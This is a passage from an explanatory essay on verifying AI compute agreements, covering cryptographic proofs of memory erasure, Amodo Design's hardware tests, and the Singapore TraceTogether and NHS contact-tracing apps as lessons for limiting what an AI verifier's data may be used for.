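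Sending enough data to fill a large machine is slow. Filling the 500 TB in a rack of AI servers over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, according to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*, a post about experiments by the firm Amodo Design. The alternative is to send a short random seed and let the machine generate the data by hashing, but a cheater could then keep only the seed and regenerate each piece of data when asked.

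Suppose the data formed a simple chain, in which each piece was the hash of the one before. A cheat could keep every tenth piece, rebuild any other with at most nine hashes, and have 90 per cent of the memory free. Bursuc and colleagues prevent this by arranging the pieces, which they call labels, in a graph of points joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. The label of a point v is

L(v) = H(v ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

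where H is a hash function that the seed determines, p₁ to pₖ are the points with arrows leading into v, and ‖ joins items as before. The machine stores m of the labels and overwrites the others as it goes.

The arrows connect the points so densely that no clever selection of labels helps a cheat. If it keeps any R labels, with R smaller than m, then at least m − R of the labels it should have stored lie at the end of a chain of at least γ missing ones. The machine has to calculate a chain in order, so extra processors don't speed it up. If a cheat can calculate q hashes within the response time, the method is secure when

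q < γ

because the cheat can't rebuild a missing label before its answer is due.

### Amodo's tests and corrections

Amodo tried the method on real hardware in 2026. An ordinary operating system keeps programs from writing directly to physical memory and may shut down a program that uses too much of it, so the team built a minimal version of Linux with the erasure program inside its core. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of the attached solid-state drive.

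The team then moved to a server with Nvidia H200 chips and had to correct the first results it published. The original analysis had left out the rule that only labels that are hard to rebuild count towards filling the memory, and these are a tiny part of the graph. Filling 130 GiB requires storing 4.4 billion labels but calculating 9.1 trillion, which would take about 61 hours at the speed Amodo measured on the server's main processor.

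Dividing the memory into chunks, each with its own small graph, cuts this time. A smaller graph needs fewer discarded labels per stored label, and the processor can work on many chunks at once. But smaller graphs have shorter chains, which limits how small the chunks can be. Amodo assumed a response time of one millisecond, in which the processor could calculate 40,900 hashes, and set γ at 65,536, the next power of two.

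| Quantity | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hash speed on the server's main processor | 40.9 million a second | Measured |
| Wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 tray, a larger Nvidia server unit | About 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 server |
| Writing to a 1 TB solid-state drive | 160 MiB a second on average, about 1 hour 35 minutes in total | Measured |
| Wiping a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the one drive |
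| Memory that can't be wiped | Less than 1 GiB | Expected, not yet achieved |

Drives were the bottleneck. The one Amodo tested had an advertised speed of 4,000 MB a second but slowed sharply after about 12 GiB. Writing to several drives in parallel might reduce the 24-hour estimate. A machine can't wipe its drives one at a time, because a cheat could move the old data to whichever drive wasn't being tested. A cheat could also hide data in a data centre's network switches, so those need wiping too, but Amodo hasn't worked out how.

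The 43-minute estimate leaves a thin safety margin. A processor that calculated this hash 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's could rebuild a missing label within the one-millisecond limit. samdorey considers one millisecond a safe overestimate, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and data-centre switches add only microseconds. A limit of a tenth of a millisecond would make the margin ten times as large. Amodo has not yet published timings for this challenge phase.

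The mathematical proof also has a gap. Its tightest bound assumes that a cheat feeds the hash function only inputs belonging to real labels. The bound for a cheat that may do anything counts each 256-bit label as only 256 − log₂ m − log₂ q bits, or about 225 bits with Amodo's chunks. That bound does not rule out a cheat that frees less than about 12 per cent of the memory. Bursuc and colleagues describe no attack that exploits this, but 12 per cent of 130 GiB is about 16 GiB, far more than the expected residue of 1 GiB.

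### When the machine belongs to the verifier

Amodo's tests wipe the prover's machines so that the prover can't carry hidden AI work from one period to the next. A prover would also want assurance that the verifier's machine, which has held the prover's secrets, has been wiped. *Memory Wipes* doesn't test that case, so what follows is inferred from how the method works.

The prover would become the challenger, choosing the seed, timing the answers and checking the labels. The formula for the labels would stay the same, and the two sides would not need to share a secret key. If the machine were in the prover's building, as in the data-centre audits, the prover could disconnect it from everything else and put the timing equipment beside it.

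However, the test fills only the memory that the challenger knows about. Amodo worked with commercial hardware of known capacity, but a verifier's machine might come from a government that wants the secrets. That government could add a memory chip that the challenger doesn't know about. It could also add a circuit that hashes faster than any commercial processor, so that q exceeded γ. The prover would have to inspect the machine for both, and inspectors can't yet rule out hidden circuits in modern chips.

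Physical traces also matter more when the aim is to erase a secret than when it is to remove malware. A faint trace of malware in a chip is harmless because malware has to run to do harm, but a secret is lost if a laboratory can read it even once. Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, described in 2001 how data can leave physical traces in memory chips. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both say that their protocols don't aim to defeat advanced forensic techniques. A cautious prover would therefore insist on keeping the machine or destroying it, as the host of a warhead inspection might.

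Unerased memory matters more on a verifier's machine than on a prover's. If 1 GiB is left on a prover's machine, that is about a thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte model, too little to continue a large hidden training run. But the same space on a verifier's machine could hold 33 million 256-bit encryption keys or half a million pages of text, and one page might be enough to describe a valuable training technique.

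Asking for more blocks doesn't solve this. If a machine with 1 TB of memory kept 1 GB of old data, about 6,900 requests would catch it with 99.9 per cent probability, taking about seven seconds at one millisecond each. If it kept only a 256-bit key, reaching the same probability would take about 216 billion requests and nearly seven years. A proof of erasure can therefore show that a verifier hasn't kept a whole model, but the parties need the output budget to protect the smallest secrets.

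The Trilateral Initiative's warhead detector had no hard drives, and an AI verifier without them would avoid the slowest part of the wipe. It could reload its program and an open model from a copy that both sides had approved. Even so, a 43-minute wipe after every check would allow at most 33 checks a day. A busy verifier would have to wipe once per batch, and until then the data from all the checks in the batch would share the same memory.

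### Copies the test can't reach

A successful test shows what a machine's memory holds at one moment, not whether data was copied out earlier. A hidden channel of 1,000 bits a second would leak about 86 million bits in a day, and erasing the memory that evening would not remove those copies. The proof is therefore useful only if the parties also control what leaves the machine during the check.

Wiping the computers that run the audit in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would not erase the prover's archive of traffic or the verifier's hashes, which are meant to be kept elsewhere. Engineers who repaired the machine may also remember what they saw. If the verifier's developers had trained a newer model on its cases, reloading that model after the wipe would bring back some of the information from those cases.

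### The price of forgetting

Erasing a verifier's memory makes its mistakes harder to correct. The builders of the Trilateral Initiative's detector struggled to trace faults that appeared only when the machine's data was hidden, and engineers have even less data for diagnosing faults in a verifier that has erased everything.

A laboratory that a verifier wrongly accuses needs the evidence to clear itself. It can still appeal if it kept its own files and handed over their hashes before the check, because another verifier can then examine the same material. A guilty laboratory, however, has an incentive to lose its files. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and the parties could apply that rule to missing files.

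That arrangement lets an honest prover contest a false alarm, but it doesn't help when the verifier misses a real violation. The prover then has no reason to ask for a recheck, and nobody else can do one once the files are deleted. Chemical weapons inspectors limit this problem by keeping sealed portions of each sample for other laboratories.

The parties would also struggle to learn how often the verifier is wrong, because they can't compare old verdicts with erased evidence. They could choose some checks at random and have a joint team audit them fully before the wipe. If 100 such audits found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 3 per cent. However, the prover would have to expose its secrets to the team in those 100 cases.

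A verifier that forgets everything can also miss a training run that a laboratory splits into stages, each under the limit, and spreads over several quarterly checks. To catch this, the verifier could sign a running total for each model and give it to the laboratory, which would have to present it at the next check. The verifier would still keep nothing, but this would work only if the laboratory could not pass off a half-trained model as a new one.

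Delaying deletion would leave time for appeals. The verifier could encrypt the evidence and split the key between the two sides, using the kind of secret sharing that Apple planned for its photo matching, so that neither side could read the evidence alone. After the appeals deadline, the prover would destroy its share. It would not need proof that the verifier had erased anything, because the verifier's share would be useless without the other. This works only if the full key never existed where the verifier could copy it. The machine that creates and splits the key could keep a copy, and no practical erasure test would find those 256 bits.

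## Contact-tracing apps under pressure to share data

Erasing a verifier's memory protects a secret only once the check is over. While the data exists, somebody may want it for another purpose, and two contact-tracing systems that governments used against COVID-19 show how such requests can turn out. Each was introduced only to warn people who had spent time near an infected person, but officials later wanted more from it. Unlike AI verifiers, these systems didn't check whether anyone had kept a rule, and their users were private citizens, who had less power to object than a state under inspection would have.

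A limit on such a system can rest on a promise, a law, not having the data, or an outside party's power to veto changes. Singapore relied on a promise and later on a law, while the app for England and Wales relied on not having the data and on Apple and Google's power to veto changes.

### Singapore's promise

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which other users were nearby. Each phone kept its own encrypted list and deleted entries after 25 days. A user who tested positive entered a PIN from the government to upload the list, and health officials then contacted the people on it.

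The officials could do this because every user had registered a mobile number and, from June 2020, a national identity number, and a government server stored both. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, explained in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021) that once the server deleted a user's registration, nobody could decrypt the data that other devices had exchanged with that user. The contact records were spread over millions of phones, but officials needed the data on that one server to identify the people in them.

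Singapore's government wanted contacts' names, so in June 2020 it dropped a plan to use the system that Apple and Google had built. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020), Balakrishnan told CNN that he wanted human tracers to know how, when, where and from whom a person had caught the virus. He thought following chains of transmission in detail was the only way to find carriers without symptoms.

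On 5 June 2020, in a reply to Parliament titled *TraceTogether Programme* (Balakrishnan, 2020), Balakrishnan promised, "This data is only used for contact tracing." The promise was already wrong, because Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code let the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and TraceTogether was not exempt.

According to the news site Mothership (2021), Balakrishnan said that a member of the public asked him in late October 2020 whether he was certain that the data would not be used in murder cases. He said his staff then checked and told him that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) applied and that the police had already asked for the data once. The public learned this on 4 January 2021, when the junior minister Desmond Tan answered an MP's question in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan,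 2021). The next day, Balakrishnan told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). By then 78 per cent of residents had joined TraceTogether.

According to Fortune (2021), the government had published the app's source code, and developers around the world had helped debug it. Their review could not have exposed the problem, because the gap was in a law they had no reason to read. Two states could likewise inspect every line of an AI verifier's code and still overlook a general power to compel evidence in the country that houses the machine.

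### The law that replaced the promise

On 8 January the government acknowledged its error, and on 1 February it introduced a bill under an urgent procedure that allows all three parliamentary readings in one sitting. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes the terms. Public agencies could use personal data from the system only for contact tracing, whatever any other law allowed. The exception was police work on seven categories of serious offence:

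- unlawful use or possession of explosives, firearms and other dangerous weapons
- terrorism
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately inflicting life-threatening injury
- drug offences that carry the death penalty
- escape from custody by someone likely to harm others
- kidnapping and hostage-taking
- serious sexual assault, such as rape

An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. Once the pandemic ended, agencies had to stop collecting the data and delete what they held.

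The law thus authorised the new use but limited it to certain offences. During the debate on 2 February, several MPs were already asking the government to add others, such as molestation and crimes against vulnerable people. In his reply, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Tan, 2021), Tan agreed that the data would help to solve those crimes but refused to add them, because the government had to weigh public safety against public health. The MPs had a sympathetic cause, and they made their requests before the police had solved any case with the data.

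In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition MP asked who would certify that a crime belonged on the list, and argued that the investigator alone should not decide. In reply, Tan described two checks inside the police: only officers of inspector rank or above could make a request, and the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve it. Tan added that the agencies holding the data could not comply if the offence was not on the list.

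By the government's own account, police use of the data stayed within the cap. In April 2022 the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, reported in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020, and had not used it in any investigation since. That request produced nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. The government had damaged its credibility by giving the police this access.

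By 30 April 2021, TraceTogether had 4,923,054 participants, about 92 per cent of everyone over six, and only 1,155 people had asked to withdraw. The low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that people accepted police access. According to Rice Media's *Forget The TraceTogether Data*, the government had announced in October 2020 that the system would become mandatory in certain circumstances, and 32 per cent of people in one survey doubted that the data would be used only for COVID-19 monitoring.

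### How the system ended

The health ministry stopped uploading Bluetooth data on 26 April 2022. At a press conference in February 2023, ministers announced that the ministry had deleted all identifiable data from its servers (Mothership, 2023). But a year later the government announced that it had also deleted registration details, which officials had kept in case a new variant forced a restart (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a different agency held the details.

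One set of TraceTogether data survived, from the May 2020 murder case. The police will keep it indefinitely because the convicted person may challenge the verdict years later, and the police may then have to disclose it. In January 2021, The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021) reported Balakrishnan's assurance that the police would delete data of no particular use. A month later he told Parliament that investigators' data would be deleted once court proceedings were over. Keeping the data breaks both assurances, but for a respectable reason, since a defendant may need the evidence. An AI verifier would face the same conflict between deletion and appeals, and a treaty should settle it before the first disputed verdict.

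The public has only the government's word for the rest of the deletion. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) called for an outside audit, but neither an audit nor a proof of erasure could rule out copies made before the deletion.

### A system with no list of contacts to hand over

Apple and Google's exposure notification system let phones find matches without telling any server who had met whom. Each phone generates a random temporary key every day and derives a second key, K, from it. It then broadcasts a code,

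code = E(K, t)

where E is an encryption function and t is the current time slot. The code changes about every 15 minutes, according to Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification*, so a phone uses about 96 codes a day. Without the key, nobody can tell that two codes came from the same phone.

When two strangers talk on a park bench, each one's phone stores the codes it receives from the other's. If one of them later tests positive and agrees to share, that person's phone uploads its temporary keys and nothing about the meeting. Every other phone downloads the published keys at least once a day, recalculates the codes those keys would have produced, and compares them with the codes it has stored. The second stranger's phone finds a match and displays a warning.

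Police who seized the server would find random keys. Police who seized a phone would find a list of codes but no register linking them to people. Some information does leak, because anyone who had recorded codes in several places could use a published key to work out which came from the same infected person. But they would need to have receivers already in place, and could do this only for people who had shared their keys.

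### The update that Apple and Google blocked

The United Kingdom first built its own app, which used a central database, and tried it on the Isle of Wight, but dropped this design on 18 June 2020. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said that the app worked well on Android phones but that Apple's software was an obstacle, according to the Press Association's *Covid-19 contact tracing app switched to Apple-Google model* (2020). Singapore had faced the same problem, because iPhones stop scanning for Bluetooth signals when an app is in the background, and repeated talks with Apple had not solved it. Singapore developed its own wearable token, while the UK adopted Apple and Google's system and the conditions attached to it.

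One of those conditions barred the app from collecting location data. This mattered because the new NHS app, launched in September 2020, also let people check in to pubs and other venues by scanning a QR code, and each phone kept a record of those visits. An update due on 8 April 2021 would have asked users who tested positive for permission to upload that record, according to LBC's *NHS Covid-19 app update which breaks Apple and Google rules delayed* (2021). Officials could then have looked for outbreaks at particular venues.

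Apple and Google refused to release an update to the NHS Covid-19 app. City AM's *NHS Covid-19 app update blocked for privacy breaches* reports that health authorities had agreed to the companies' ban on location tracking when they adopted the contact-tracing system. The old version stayed in the app stores, and other changes to venue check-ins went ahead.

The design that kept contacts off the server did not prevent this request, because it had never covered venue visits. The check-in feature had since created a record of those visits on every phone that used it. Users could have declined to upload their records, but only the companies' veto kept the app from offering the option.

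### What the narrow design cost

A 2021 study in *Nature* by Chris Wymant and co-authors estimated how many infections the NHS app prevented between its launch and the end of December 2020. *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021), a blog post by one of the co-authors, gives the study's two estimates. A model based on the number of daily notifications put the total at 284,000 cases, with a range from 108,000 to 450,000. A statistical comparison of areas with different numbers of users put it at 594,000, with a range from 317,000 to 914,000. Given the 1.9 million cases recorded in the period, the app cut the total by about 13 per cent on the first estimate and 24 per cent on the second.

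The study was observational, so places with many users might have had fewer cases for other reasons. The researchers matched neighbouring local authorities to reduce this problem. An app update on 29 October 2020 happened to provide a better test, because it changed the settings that determined which contacts counted as risky. Each infected user then triggered 2.9 times as many notifications, and the estimated effect of the app grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. If the app had seemed effective only because careful people were more likely to install it, the new settings should have made little difference.

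Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the first full year. It multiplies five numbers for each day:

cases averted = N × i × s × r × c

N is the number of notifications, and i is the share of notified people who were infected. The factor s is the share of their infectious period that fell between the notification and when they would otherwise have found out they were infected. The factor r is the proportion by which they cut risky contacts in that time, and c is the number of later infections that each avoided infection would have caused. The result was about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths averted. The app sent about 7 million notifications that year, so roughly seven people were asked to change their plans for every case it prevented.

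The app could count N but did not record whether anyone stayed at home, so Kendall and colleagues had to assume a value for r. For the months before the Delta variant they used 60 per cent, with a plausible range from 38 to 82. The estimate is 2.2 times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom. Largely because of this uncertainty, their figure of 1 million could be as low as 450,000 or as high as 1.4 million.

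Other gaps came directly from the privacy rules. If someone entered positive tests on different days, the researchers could not tell that it was one person. They also didn't know how many people heard from both the app and a human tracer. Because the app did not track location, they could not repeat the comparison between areas once people began to travel again in spring 2021. Some of the uncertainty was unrelated to the app. Until that spring, people without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test after a notification, so many of their infections went unrecorded.

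Hancock had complained in 2020 that the companies' limits would make it harder for the NHS to spot "flare ups", according to PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock says people will have to ‘self-declare’*. Nobody has measured how many infections the missing information caused. The evidence shows that the narrow app prevented many infections and that its limits made it much harder to evaluate. Singapore's officials reported that TraceTogether and other digital tools had cut the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than one and a half. But there was no comparison group, so the figures don't show which approach saved more lives.

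### What it takes to lift each limit

Singapore's promise to use its app's data only for contact tracing failed without anyone deciding to break it, because the police already had the legal power to obtain the data. A promise about an AI verifier could fail in the same way if the officials making it had not checked which existing laws gave access to the verifier's records.

Lifting a legal limit takes a public act. Singapore's MPs had to ask openly for more offences to be covered, and a minister had to answer them. But Parliament could have loosened the limit as quickly as it created it in February 2021, using the same urgent procedure. A law also binds only the state that passes it, so a state with secrets in a rival's verifier would have to rely on the rival's parliament and courts.

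A limit on data sharing is harder to reverse when the data was never collected. If officials had wanted contact records in England, they would have needed new software, and even then they could have collected only contacts from that day on. In Cankaya's data-centre design, by contrast, a new program could search years of archived records. An AI verifier can't fully copy the app's protection, because it has to see the prover's data to judge it. It can come closer by running inside the prover's building and never sending the data out, much as each phone compared the codes itself.

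The companies' veto covered a new feature that nobody had planned for and that the other limits had missed. But it worked only because the UK needed the companies' software. Singapore gave people its own tokens, so it was never subject to the veto. Similarly, a supplier's refusal to approve a broader AI verifier would restrain only a government that could not build its own.

### A veto that voters could not remove

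Meyer (2021) reported the blocked update under the headline *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*, and there is a case for finding the companies' power alarming. An elected government wanted to add an optional feature during an epidemic, and two foreign companies stopped it. British voters could not remove the people who made the decision. The companies' power came from their control of nearly all smartphones, and no public body had given it to them. They might also use it to protect their own business.

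Several facts make the veto look less arbitrary. The companies could refuse an app but could not order the NHS to do anything. They applied a rule that the health authorities had accepted in advance, and their refusal left the existing app running. Kendall and colleagues note that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the public privacy regulator, also approved the app's design, including the data it collected.

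Giving the veto to that regulator alone would have made the veto more accountable but easier for the government to overcome, since Parliament can change a regulator's powers. The companies could resist partly because the government that wanted the data had no authority over them. That independence did not mean they would reliably protect privacy in general. Four months after the blocked update, Apple announced its plan to match customers' photos against a hidden list, and no outside party could veto it.

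A treaty would face the same difficulty in choosing who may veto wider questions for an AI verifier. The parties could give the veto holder some of the companies' independence, and add some accountability, by requiring written reasons for each refusal and allowing the veto holder to be replaced only when both sides agree.
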